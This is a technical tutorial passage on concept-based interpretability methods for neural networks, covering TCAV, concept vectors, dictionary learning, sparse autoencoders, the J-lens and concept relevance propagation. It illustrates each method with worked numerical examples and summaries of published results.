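The last step uses photographs of zebras. For each photograph x, the method computes how fast the "zebra" logit changes as the activations move along v:

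```
S(x)  =  limit as ε → 0 of [ logit(a(x) + ε·v) − logit(a(x)) ] / ε
      =  (gradient of the logit at a(x)) · v

TCAV  =  (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)
```

S is a directional derivative that measures sensitivity to a whole concept, as a gradient does for a single pixel. A TCAV score near 1 means moving towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit for almost every zebra photograph. A score near 0.5 means the effect has no consistent sign.

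Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers. Red was important for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and the concept "female" for "apron". For "dumbbell", they collected 30 images of each concept with a search engine, and arms mattered more than the other concepts they tested. These results are plausible, but they could compare the scores with an approximately known answer only in a separate experiment with captioned images.

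They also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. This is consistent with the network often mistaking grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight. The scores gave her something specific to check, though they did not prove that the aneurysms caused the errors.

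### A turn of 21 degrees reverses the answer

In the small network, the output is 2·h1 − h2, so its gradient in the hidden layer is (2, −1). Two possible CAVs give opposite results:

```
v = (0.6, 0.8)       S = 2·0.6 − 0.8    =  0.4
v = (0.28, 0.96)     S = 2·0.28 − 0.96  = −0.4
```

The angle between these directions is only about 21 degrees, and both could come from the same concept images. Suppose the concept images' average activations are (4, 5), and the CAV is that average minus the random images' average, scaled to length 1. If the random images average (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4). If another random set averages (2.6, 0.2), the difference is (1.4, 4.8). Both differences have length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the two CAVs above.

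In a large layer, an even smaller change can flip the sign of S. The sign flips where the CAV is at a right angle to the gradient, and in a layer of 1,000 units a randomly chosen direction is typically within about 2 degrees of a right angle. A real CAV may also be close to a right angle, although it is not random.

The example also shows how coarse the score can be. Because the output is a weighted sum of h1 and h2, its gradient in the hidden layer is (2, −1) for every input. Every image therefore has the same S for a given CAV, and TCAV is 1 for the first CAV and 0 for the second. The score can only be 0 or 1 whenever the rest of the network is linear, as it usually is between the last hidden layer and the logits. A score of 1 in that layer comes from the same calculation repeated for every zebra photograph, so using hundreds of photographs adds no evidence.

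A TCAV score strictly between 0 and 1 requires a nonlinear step after the chosen layer. For example, the layer can be the two pixels and the direction can be (1, 0), which brightens the left pixel. Then S is −1 for images where h2 is on and 2 for images where h2 is off. If h2 is off in three out of ten images, the TCAV score is 0.3.

Counting signs also discards the size of the effect. If four images have sensitivities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −5, TCAV is 0.75 although the average sensitivity is about −1.2. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use the magnitudes instead. A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because S can be negative for every image or exactly zero for every image. The car detector's output is saturated when both headlights are on, so TCAV would give "headlight" a score of 0, the same as if headlights lowered the output.

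### The significance test

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both sets are random. To filter out meaningless results, Kim and colleagues keep the same concept images but train a new CAV against a new random set, typically 500 times, and compute a score each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with half the usual significance threshold because they test two hypotheses. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra" but failed this test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important.

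A statistically significant result can still reflect a very small effect. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error over 500 runs is about 0.009, so an average of 0.53 is more than three standard errors above the null value of 0.5.

The test also uses the same concept images in every run, so a meaningless concept could pass. A fixed set of 30 unrelated photographs has its own average colours and shapes, which may point all 500 CAVs in a similar direction and produce consistent scores. A stricter test would also replace the concept images with random sets and check that the real concept's scores differ from those of the random sets.

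### Regression vectors for graded measures

Many medical concepts are matters of degree, such as the size of the nuclei in a tissue sample. For these, Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, replace the classifier with a linear regression that predicts the measure from the activations:

```
measure(x) = v · a(x) + error
```

The vector v, scaled to a length of 1, is called a regression concept vector, and the formula for S stays the same. The fit's R² on new images shows how well the layer encodes the measure. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as always guessing the average. When Graziani and colleagues gave the regression random values to predict, R² was zero or negative.

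Their main example is a network that detects breast tumours in microscope images with 92% accuracy. They fitted the vectors on 300 image patches in which people had outlined the nuclei. In the last layer they tested, R² for the area of the nuclei was 0.46 when they treated each position in the feature maps as a separate feature, and 0.60 when they kept only the highest activation in each map. Taking the maximum discards position, which makes sense here because the area of a nucleus doesn't depend on where it lies. But in one early layer, it reduced R² from 0.32 to zero.

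To summarise a class, Graziani and colleagues use a bidirectional score, Br:

```
Br = R² · (average of S) / (standard deviation of S)
```

They then divide by the largest absolute value among the concepts, so one concept always gets 1 or −1. These are the results for the tumour network:

| Measure of the nuclei | TCAV | Br |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Texture contrast | 0.72 | 0.27 |
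| Texture uniformity | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Texture correlation | 0.01 | −1 |

The two scores conflict for area. Most images had no positive sensitivity to it, but the average sensitivity was slightly positive. This can happen when a few large positive values outweigh many small negative ones.

Br mainly measures how consistent the sensitivities are, although Graziani and colleagues present it as adding information about magnitude. Doubling every sensitivity also doubles the standard deviation, which leaves Br unchanged. In the small network's hidden layer, S is the same for every image, so the standard deviation is zero and Br would be infinite.

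In a simpler test, a network with one hidden layer distinguished handwritten ones from zeros. The TCAV scores for area, eccentricity (how elongated the digit is) and perimeter were exactly 0, 1 and 0, as expected when only a weighted sum and a final squashing function follow the layer. The scores of 0 are better read as evidence that a larger area or perimeter counts against "one", as the Br scores of −1.0 and −0.92 also indicate. Graziani and colleagues instead conclude that TCAV identified only eccentricity as relevant.

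The method also worked fairly well for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease in premature babies. Regressions on averaged feature maps predicted the curvature, twisting and width of blood vessels with an R² of 0.54 to 0.80. This shows that the layers encode these measures, but a high R² does not guarantee that S has the right sign.

The small network is a counterexample. While h2 is on, h1 + h2 equals 4·x1, so a regression can predict the left pixel's brightness perfectly. The regression's direction is (1, 1), or (0.71, 0.71) after scaling, which gives an S of 0.71, yet brightening the left pixel lowers the output at a rate of 1. The sign is wrong because raising h1 and h2 equally corresponds to brightening both pixels. Brightening only the left pixel raises h1 by 1 and h2 by 3, and S along that direction, (1, 3), is −0.32. The direction that best predicts a concept from the activations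 can therefore differ from the direction in which the activations move when the concept increases.

### Mean-difference vectors

CAVs from a trained classifier have the same problem, because training chooses w to separate the groups. The alternative is to use the difference between the two groups' average activations, as in the 21-degree example. In the small network, this difference points along (1, 3) and gives S the correct sign if the concept images have a brighter left pixel, the right pixel is equally bright on average in both groups, and h2 is on throughout. If the groups differ in other ways, perhaps because more of the striped images were taken outdoors, the vector includes those differences too.

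Frederik Pahde and colleagues call this version PatternCAV. Another version, FastCAV, subtracts the average of all the images instead of the average of the random ones. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept Activation Vectors* that the two vectors differ only in length. Length doesn't affect the sign of S, so their TCAV scores are identical.

### How many random images are enough

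Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study how much a CAV changes when the user draws a new random set. They prove that its variance, summed over all its entries, falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Their experiments with images, tables and text, and with models that combine images with text, agree with this for N between 10 and 300. They recommend mean-difference vectors, which gave the lowest variance for a given amount of computation, and cite a result that these are about 46 times faster to compute than CAVs from logistic regression, a common linear classifier.

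The proof treats the concept images as fixed, but another user would have collected different ones. For mean-difference vectors, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues give a formula that includes both sources of variation:

```
variance = (variance among random images) / N_random + (variance among concept images) / N_concept
```

The concept images are likely to be the main source of uncertainty, because random images are easy to obtain, whereas a concept in Broden, a widely used collection, has about 50 images on average. If both groups vary equally, going from 50 to 5,000 random images while keeping 50 concept images only halves the total variance.

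The TCAV score can remain unstable even when the CAV is stable. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the score levelled off while the variance of the CAV kept falling. They attribute this to borderline images, whose sensitivity is close to zero. Suppose the small network's CAV settles at (0.45, 0.89), which is at a right angle to the gradient (2, −1). Even a tiny error in the CAV then makes S positive or negative with about equal probability, so the TCAV score jumps between 1 and 0. If the true sensitivity is small but not exactly zero, the sign should eventually settle, but that may take far more images than anyone uses.

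Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise users who want a stable score to divide the random images among several runs and average the results. With s runs, the variance of the average falls as 1/s. Users who need the direction itself, for example to steer a model, should use all the images to train one CAV.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute the advice to split the data in *α-TCAV*. A smaller set gives a noisier CAV, which pulls the expected score towards 0.5. For example, suppose an image's sensitivity is one standard error above zero when a single CAV uses all the data. That CAV has an 84% probability of giving the correct sign. If the data is split into ten sets, the probability for each CAV is only 62%. Averaging the ten runs gives a more stable score, but a less informative one.

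α-TCAV uses all the data for one CAV and replaces the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. Each image contributes a number between 0 and 1:

```
contribution(x) = Φ( κ · S(x) / standard error of S(x) )
```

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive values. The standard error measures how much S would vary if the user drew new example images. With κ = 1, an image whose S is one standard error above zero contributes 0.84, and one whose S is a tenth of a standard error above zero contributes 0.54, while ordinary TCAV counts both as 1. Under certain statistical assumptions, the contribution is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

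This reduces the variance of a borderline image's contribution but does not eliminate it. If the true sensitivity is zero, S divided by its standard error has the same distribution however many images the user collects, and the contribution is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the yes-or-no count. Setting κ to 1/√(s − 1) gives the same expected score as splitting the data into s runs, with about a third less variance. For a borderline image and ten runs, the variance is about 0.016 instead of 0.025. However, this setting also pulls the score towards 0.5 again.

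Schnoor and colleagues set κ = 1, which makes the score a measure of confidence about the sign. A concept with a tiny effect can score close to 1 if the user has enough images to measure that effect precisely. The score is therefore useful for finding out whether a concept helps a class at all, but it is a poor way to rank concepts by effect size.

### The choice of comparison images

The CAV converges as the user collects more random images, but the direction it converges to depends on the kind of images. In the earlier example, one source of random images averaged (1, 1) and another (2.6, 0.2). The two sources would keep giving scores of 1 and 0, however many images the user took from each. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which CAVs computed for the same concept from different datasets could point in quite different directions.

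Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues consider the choice of non-concept images "rather arbitrary" and largely overlooked. To illustrate the worst case, they manipulated a CAV for a small image classifier so that the sensitivities of three classes shifted towards signs chosen in advance. They did this directly in the activation space, so their result does not show how much the scores would change between two reasonable sets of random photographs.

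Another difficulty is that the CAVs of related concepts often overlap. For instance, striped, dotted and meshed textures all have strong contrasts, so the CAV for each may partly represent contrast. Kim and colleagues therefore also compute relative CAVs, which compare a concept with related concepts instead of with random images. For stripes, the comparison images would be dotted and meshed textures. This removes what the textures have in common, so the score measures the class's sensitivity to what distinguishes stripes from dots and meshes, rather than to stripes as a whole.

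Suppose that in the small network's hidden layer, striped images average (4, 5), dotted ones (3.5, 3) and random ones (1, 1). Using differences between averages, without scaling them to a length of 1, the sensitivities are:

```
striped − random = (3, 4)        S = 6 − 4 =  2
dotted − random  = (2.5, 2)      S = 5 − 2 =  3
striped − dotted = (0.5, 2)      S = 1 − 2 = −1
```

Stripes and dots both have a TCAV score of 1 when compared with random images, but stripes have a score of 0 when compared with dots. Moving from the activations of a random image to those of a striped one would raise the output, but moving from those of a dotted image to those of a striped one would lower it. Many of Kim and colleagues' published scores, including those for zebras, are relative, so they show which of the tested textures mattered more, but not how much any of them mattered alone.

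### Different layers and altered examples

TCAV needs a separate CAV for every layer, and the results often disagree. He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) try to remove these disagreements in *GCAV*. They compress each layer's CAV for a concept into a vector of a common length, train a second network to bring the vectors from different layers closer together, and merge them into one global vector. They then translate this vector back into each layer and compute TCAV scores as usual. For "zebra" in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, the averages over all layers were as follows, with standard deviations in brackets:

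| Concept | Separate CAVs | Global vector |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.78 (0.19) | 0.70 (0.04) |
| Zigzagged | 0.65 (0.23) | 0.50 (0.03) |
| Dotted | 0.46 (0.22) | 0.37 (0.02) |

The scores vary much less between layers, but the training procedure penalised this variation, so the reduction is weak evidence that the new scores are more accurate. Scores may also vary because layers represent a concept differently. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could recognise colours from the activations of any layer, but recognised objects better from those of later layers. Forcing scores to agree across layers can hide such differences.

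The global vector does not reliably separate related concepts either. In MobileNetV2, a smaller classifier, "zigzagged" had a slightly higher average score for "zebra" than "striped" did (0.62 against 0.60), and it still scored higher with the global vector (0.63 against 0.60).

Small, deliberate changes to the concept images can also make TCAV rate an irrelevant concept as important or an important one as irrelevant, as Brown and Kvinge (2022) showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*. He et al. tested their global vector against such an attack on the concept "dotted" for "zebra". In the layer that the attack targeted, the ordinary TCAV score rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the global score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the global score still rose from 0.37 to 0.53, which changed dots from a concept that mostly counts against "zebra" to one that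 slightly favours it.

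## Finding concepts without labelled examples

TCAV can test only concepts for which somebody has collected examples. Someone who wants to know how a classifier recognises basketball photographs would probably test "ball" and perhaps "hoop". *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) searched for recurring patterns automatically and found that the most important one for Inception v3 was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers then looked at 50 of the training photographs and saw a jersey in 48.

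A search like this can fail in three ways. It may find a direction that doesn't matter to the network, people may give a direction the wrong name, or the list of directions may be incomplete. These failures need different tests because the network may never use a correctly named direction, and a list of accurately named directions may still lack the one that caused a mistake.

### One matrix, several factorisations

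To search without labels, the analyst runs many images or patches through the network and collects one layer's activation vectors in a matrix A, with one row per patch and one column per unit. The method then approximates A as a product of two matrices:

```
A ≈ U · V        chosen to minimise ‖A − U·V‖²
```

The quantity to minimise is the sum of the squared errors over all entries. Each row of V is a concept direction, and V as a whole is the dictionary. Each row of U contains the coefficients for one patch, which give the amount of each direction in it. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that several popular methods solve this same problem under different constraints:

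| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| k-means clustering | Each patch uses exactly one direction, with a coefficient of 1 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The directions are perpendicular |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No entry of U or V is negative |
| Sparse autoencoder | A trained network computes U, and most of its entries are zero |

Suppose a layer has three units, and three patches show a jersey, a ball, and a jersey with a ball:

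```
                      A             U           V
jersey            (2, 1, 0)      (1, 0)     (2, 1, 0)
ball              (0, 1, 2)  =   (0, 1)  ·  (0, 1, 2)
jersey and ball   (2, 2, 2)      (1, 1)
```

NMF finds this factorisation, which has one direction for jerseys and one for balls. No other pair of directions fits exactly without negative numbers, apart from rescaled or reordered versions of this pair.

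PCA also fits the matrix exactly, but with the directions (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1). The jersey patch is their sum, the ball patch is their difference, and the third patch is twice the first direction. The directions correspond roughly to "jersey and ball together" and "jersey rather than ball". K-means has to group the third patch with one of the others, which leaves a squared error of 2.5. NMF and PCA both reconstruct this matrix perfectly using different directions, so a perfect reconstruction is poor evidence that a method has found the concepts a person would recognise.

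Fel and colleagues compared the three methods on ten classes of photographs. They measured instability by repeating each search on different subsets of the images and comparing the resulting directions. These are the results for ResNet50, a standard image classifier:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Coefficients equal to zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
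| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

They favour NMF as a compromise. It reconstructs the activations almost as well as PCA, and its directions change much less with the choice of images.

### ACE and CRAFT

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), developed by Ghorbani and colleagues, segments each image of a class three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so that the pieces range from whole objects to patches of texture. It resizes every piece to the network's input size, records the activations and clusters them with k-means. It then discards pieces far from the centre of their cluster and ranks the clusters by TCAV score.

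To check whether the clusters made sense to people, the researchers showed 30 participants sets of six images, five from one concept and one from another. The participants found the odd one out 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts that people had labelled by hand. This test measures whether a cluster looks coherent, but a coherent cluster may have no effect on the network's output.

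A separate test measured the concepts' effect on the classifier's output. Keeping only the segments of the five highest-ranked concepts preserved about 80% of the classifier's accuracy, and removing them made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. The researchers also scattered examples of a class's four top concepts on a blank background, in no sensible arrangement. For 20 of the 100 classes, the classifier still recognised more than 80% of these images.

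ACE fills the area around each segment with a baseline value, which makes the segments unusual inputs. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses rectangular crops instead, since many classifiers are trained on crops. It applies NMF to the crops' activations. It selects images by the network's prediction rather than by the correct label, so the concepts can also explain errors. For example, a classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear while shovelling snow.

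If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. When participants saw a crop and had to choose between the original group and the smaller one, they chose the smaller group about 75% of the time.

CRAFT ranks concepts by their Sobol index, a statistical measure of how much of the variation in the output involves each concept. To compute it, CRAFT repeatedly multiplies each concept's coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1 and runs the rest of the network. If the logit were the ball coefficient plus 3 times the jersey coefficient, and both coefficients were 1, the index would be 0.9 for the jersey and 0.1 for the ball, because variance grows with the square of the effect. The index has no sign, so the jersey would still get 0.9 if it lowered the logit by 3 instead of raising it.

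The CRAFT paper also tests whether the concepts help people predict what a classifier will do. Participants studied images along with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output for new images. A score of 1 means that they did as well as people who had seen no explanations:

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
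| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

CRAFT was clearly the most useful explanation for huskies and wolves, where the classifier had a bias that participants could discover. It was also the most useful for leaves, but only by a small margin, and none of the explanations helped with foxes.

### Directions chosen for relevance

The factorisations above ignore how the rest of the network responds to the activations. A pattern can vary a great deal from image to image and have little effect on the output. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, therefore choose directions by their relevance. Their principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the direction u, of length 1, that maximises this quantity:

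```
relevance of u = average over images of (u · a) · (u · c)
```

Here a is the activation vector, and c contains each unit's relevance divided by its activation. For gradient times input, c is the gradient, which is always (2, −1) in the small network's hidden layer.

Suppose two inputs give the hidden activations (2, 0.5) and (2, 1.5). Only h2 varies, so ordinary PCA gives the direction of h2, (0, 1), whose average relevance is 1·(−1) = −1. PRCA gives the direction of h1, (1, 0), whose average relevance is 2·2 = 4. The two relevances add up to the average output of 3. PRCA's direction has more relevance than the whole output because it leaves out h2, which has negative relevance.

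Chormai and colleagues kept a single direction in one layer, computed a heatmap from its relevance and ran a deletion test on it, in which a lower score means the output fell faster. On the image classifier VGG16, PRCA scored 5.36, compared with 7.92 for a version of PCA that doesn't subtract the average and 9.28 for a random direction. PRCA also beat the heatmap from the full layer, which scored 5.97. The researchers suggest that evidence against the class had been hiding some relevant patches in the full heatmap, as we would expect from the small example. But on a newer classifier, the full heatmap was slightly better, at 3.75 against 3.84 for PRCA.

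Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the entire activation space into several perpendicular subspaces, each meant to capture one part of the network's strategy. Its objective combines two kinds of average:

- Over images, it takes the root mean square of each subspace's positive relevance, which rewards subspaces that matter greatly in some images. Relevances of 4 and 0 give 2.83, while 2 and 2 give only 2.
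- Over subspaces, it averages the square roots and squares the result, which rewards an even division. Totals of 4 and 0 give 1, while 2 and 2 give 2.

For basketball photographs, four subspaces seemed to correspond to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. ACE, a different method applied to a different network, had also found the outfits, which makes both results less likely to be accidental.

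On VGG16, removing patches according to the four DRSA heatmaps scored 2.81, compared with 5.97 for one undivided heatmap (lower is better). Dividing the space at random scored 4.07, so more than half of the improvement came from simply having several heatmaps. An otherwise identical method that ignored the network's response scored 3.20. On the newer classifier, ignoring the response made no difference. PRCA and DRSA also depend on the relevance scores they start from, so an unsuitable propagation rule can lead to unsuitable subspaces.

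### Sparse autoencoders

A layer may represent many more concepts than it has units, as long as only a few are present at a time. Sparse autoencoders look for a dictionary that is large enough to hold them. They have become a central tool for studying language models. The autoencoder is a small separate network that takes an activation vector a and tries to reproduce it:

```
z    = ReLU(W_enc · a + b_enc)          feature activations, mostly zero
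â    = W_dec · z + b_dec                reconstruction
loss = ‖a − â‖² + α · (sum of z)
```

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction in the dictionary. The loss adds the reconstruction error to a sparsity penalty, and α sets the balance between them. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more features than units could reproduce the activations perfectly using countless mixtures of features. TopK, a popular alternative, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations for each input.

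The jersey and ball patches show an unintended effect of the penalty. Autoencoders usually scale their directions to length 1. If the dictionary has one direction for jersey and one for ball, the patch containing both needs 2.24 of each, so its penalty is 4.47 times α. If the dictionary also has the direction (1, 1, 1), scaled to length 1, the patch needs only 3.46 of that direction, so its penalty is 3.46 times α. Both dictionaries reconstruct the patch exactly, so training favours an extra feature for "jersey with ball" over a combination of two general ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) note a related tendency in earlier work, where larger autoencoders replaced one general feature with several specific ones.

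A dictionary also lets us remove a concept more cleanly. In their work on image similarity, Roberts and colleagues subtract a feature's direction multiplied by its coefficient. Removing "ball" from (2, 2, 2) this way leaves (2, 1, 0), which is exactly the jersey patch. Erasing everything along the ball direction would also remove some of the jersey and leave (2, 0.8, −0.4), which a ReLU layer can't produce because it contains a negative activation.

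To name a feature, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and describe what they have in common. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied a classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, using a sparse autoencoder to represent each vector of 768 activations in terms of 8,192 features. Sharma inspected the 50 patches that activated each feature most and identified features for cockpits, rows of cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. The reconstructions explained 99.8% of the variance in the activations, which suggests that little information was lost but does not test whether the names are accurate.

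### Whether the features are real

If an autoencoder discovers features that exist in the network, training it again from different random starting weights should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order and matched their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its match's. The two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of about 33,000 features. The two for the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of 131,000.

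A similarity above this threshold of 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance, because random directions in a large layer are almost perpendicular. But the threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees between two features, and a turn of 21 degrees was enough to reverse a TCAV result in the small network. Two "shared" features can therefore have opposite effects on an output.

The amount of overlap depends heavily on the settings. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training and with the ordinary sparsity penalty than with TopK, and less when more features could be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an even stronger effect of the number of active features. In autoencoders trained on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active features per input, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Training several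 autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so the paper also tries to use statistics from a single run to predict which features are stable. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time.

Unstable features may still reflect something about the network. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable features from different runs tended to lie in the same part of the activation space, much as the NMF and PCA directions in the jersey example span the same plane. The autoencoders may have found a region that the network uses and divided it into features arbitrarily. This conclusion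 is fairly loose because the region's effective dimension was about 60% of the layer's.

The language model's predictions also depended more on stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction, passed the result to the later layers and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Unstable features are active less often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them. Removing the stable features still worsened the predictions much more.

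Stability is limited evidence, because a pattern in the text can produce the same feature every time even if the language model doesn't use it. A network with random weights is a useful control. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Heap and colleagues that autoencoders trained on randomly initialised transformers can still produce features with plausible descriptions. A random network still gives each token a different vector, so a feature can pick out percent signs accurately even though the network has learned nothing about percentages. Researchers who claim that a feature reflects learning should therefore show that autoencoders trained on randomly initialised copies of the network don't also find it.

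When a concept is already labelled, finding its direction with a linear probe or a mean-difference vector takes less compute than training an autoencoder. An autoencoder's feature should at least match these methods in detecting the concept or steering the model. The main potential advantage of an autoencoder is finding concepts that nobody had thought to label.

### Whether the names are right

People don't always agree on what a set of examples shows. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe each ACE concept in one word, 56% on average gave the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". A list of importance scores would look different depending on the name the analyst chose.

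A feature's strongest examples can also fit several names equally well. One of Sharma's features responded mostly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines, but all of its top patches came from Boeing 737s. "Landing gear" and "Boeing 737" are very different explanations of a prediction. More of the same patches would not show which is better, but photographs of other aircraft with their landing gear down might.

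For language models, a second language model usually names the features by writing descriptions of them, which makes it practical to name and test thousands. Paulo and Belrose tested such descriptions with detection scoring, in which a model is given only the description and judges which passages activate the feature. They tested each description on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't, so guessing would be right about half the time. The average score was 0.72, which is well above guessing but still means many passages were misjudged, and only a quarter of the descriptions scored above 0.8.

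Stable features tend to have better descriptions. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, 4.5 times as many stable as unstable features had a perfect detection score. Descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles or broader meanings, while the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones.

A feature that can be described well may still not appear when training is repeated. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but the second training run had no similar feature.

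### What one dictionary leaves out

A single autoencoder finds only some of a language model's features. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders and found that about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. This proportion fell only slowly as they added autoencoders. If an analyst finds no feature related to deception in one autoencoder, the language model may lack the concept, or that autoencoder may have missed it.

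Gerasimov and colleagues suggest pooling the features of several runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features most likely to reappear and briefly trained a new autoencoder that started from them. It reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. This method makes a dictionary more reproducible but can make it less complete, because selecting for stability removes rare concepts that only some runs detect.

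### Reading words from a language model's activations

A recent method avoids learning a dictionary and naming its entries afterwards. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, assign one direction to each token in a language model's vocabulary, so every direction comes with a name. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is based on how activations in a given layer affect what the language model writes at that position and later:

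```
J             = average of [ rate of change of the final layer's vector with respect to this layer's vector ]
token scores  = softmax( W_U · norm(J · a) )
```

The average covers a thousand prompts and many positions in each. W_U is the matrix the language model uses to turn its final vector into logits, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Each row of W_U · J is the direction for one token, and the highest-scoring tokens describe the activation vector a.

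Averaging is meant to separate an activation's general effect on what the model writes from its effect in one particular context, but it can hide differences between contexts. In the small network, the gradients at the two inputs from the first section are (−1, 3) and (2, 2), which average to (0.5, 2.5). The average is positive for x1, although a small increase in x1 lowers the output at the first input.

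In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the top token in several layers was "orange", although the model's output had nothing to do with fruit. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, "nine" appeared in the later layers, followed by "seven".

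To test whether these directions affect the output, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the amounts of two token directions in its activations. When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. Some success was expected, because the method chooses directions for their effect on output tokens.

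The researchers also computed a mean-difference vector for each concept by taking the activations for "Tell me about" that concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a combination of 16 token directions and a remainder, and scaled both parts to the same size. Swapping the token part put the new item among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the remainder, even though the token part made up just 6–7% of the vector's variance. The token part, which the lens can read, therefore matters most for naming the concept, but the experiment doesn't show what the remainder does in other tasks.

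The simpler logit lens applies W_U directly to a layer's activations, as if every layer used the same coordinates as the final layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that it captured much of the same structure as the J-lens and agreed closely with it in the last several layers, but was less reliable in earlier ones. The J-lens also gave mostly meaningless words in roughly the first third of the model.

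The method's most obvious weakness is that it is incomplete. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to express, although the paper describes extensions for short phrases. The researchers also approximated whole activation vectors as sums of a few token directions, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative coefficients. These sums never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations. If "deception" is missing from the top tokens, the concept may still be present in a form the lens cannot detect.

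## Tracing relevance through internal concepts

Relevance propagation scores every hidden unit as it works down to the pixels, but most users look only at the pixel scores. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues used on the three faces, also uses the hidden units' scores. It traces the relevance of chosen hidden units down to the input, so each unit can have its own heatmap. Related methods do this with concept directions or sparse autoencoder features.

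### One heatmap per hidden unit

To make an ordinary heatmap for "dog", relevance propagation starts from the "dog" logit and gives all other logits a relevance of zero. CRP makes the same kind of selection in the hidden layers. It adds a mask m to the basic rule, with m_j = 1 for the units to keep and 0 for the others:

```
R_i = Σ over j of (z_ij / z_j) · m_j · R_j
```

In the small network at x1 = 1, x2 = 2, h1 has a relevance of 6 and h2 has −1. Keeping one or both of them gives:

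```
                 x1     x2     sum
h1 only           2      4       6
h2 only          −3      2      −1
both             −1      6       5
```

The last row is the ordinary result, and its −1 hides the fact that x1 both supports and opposes the output.

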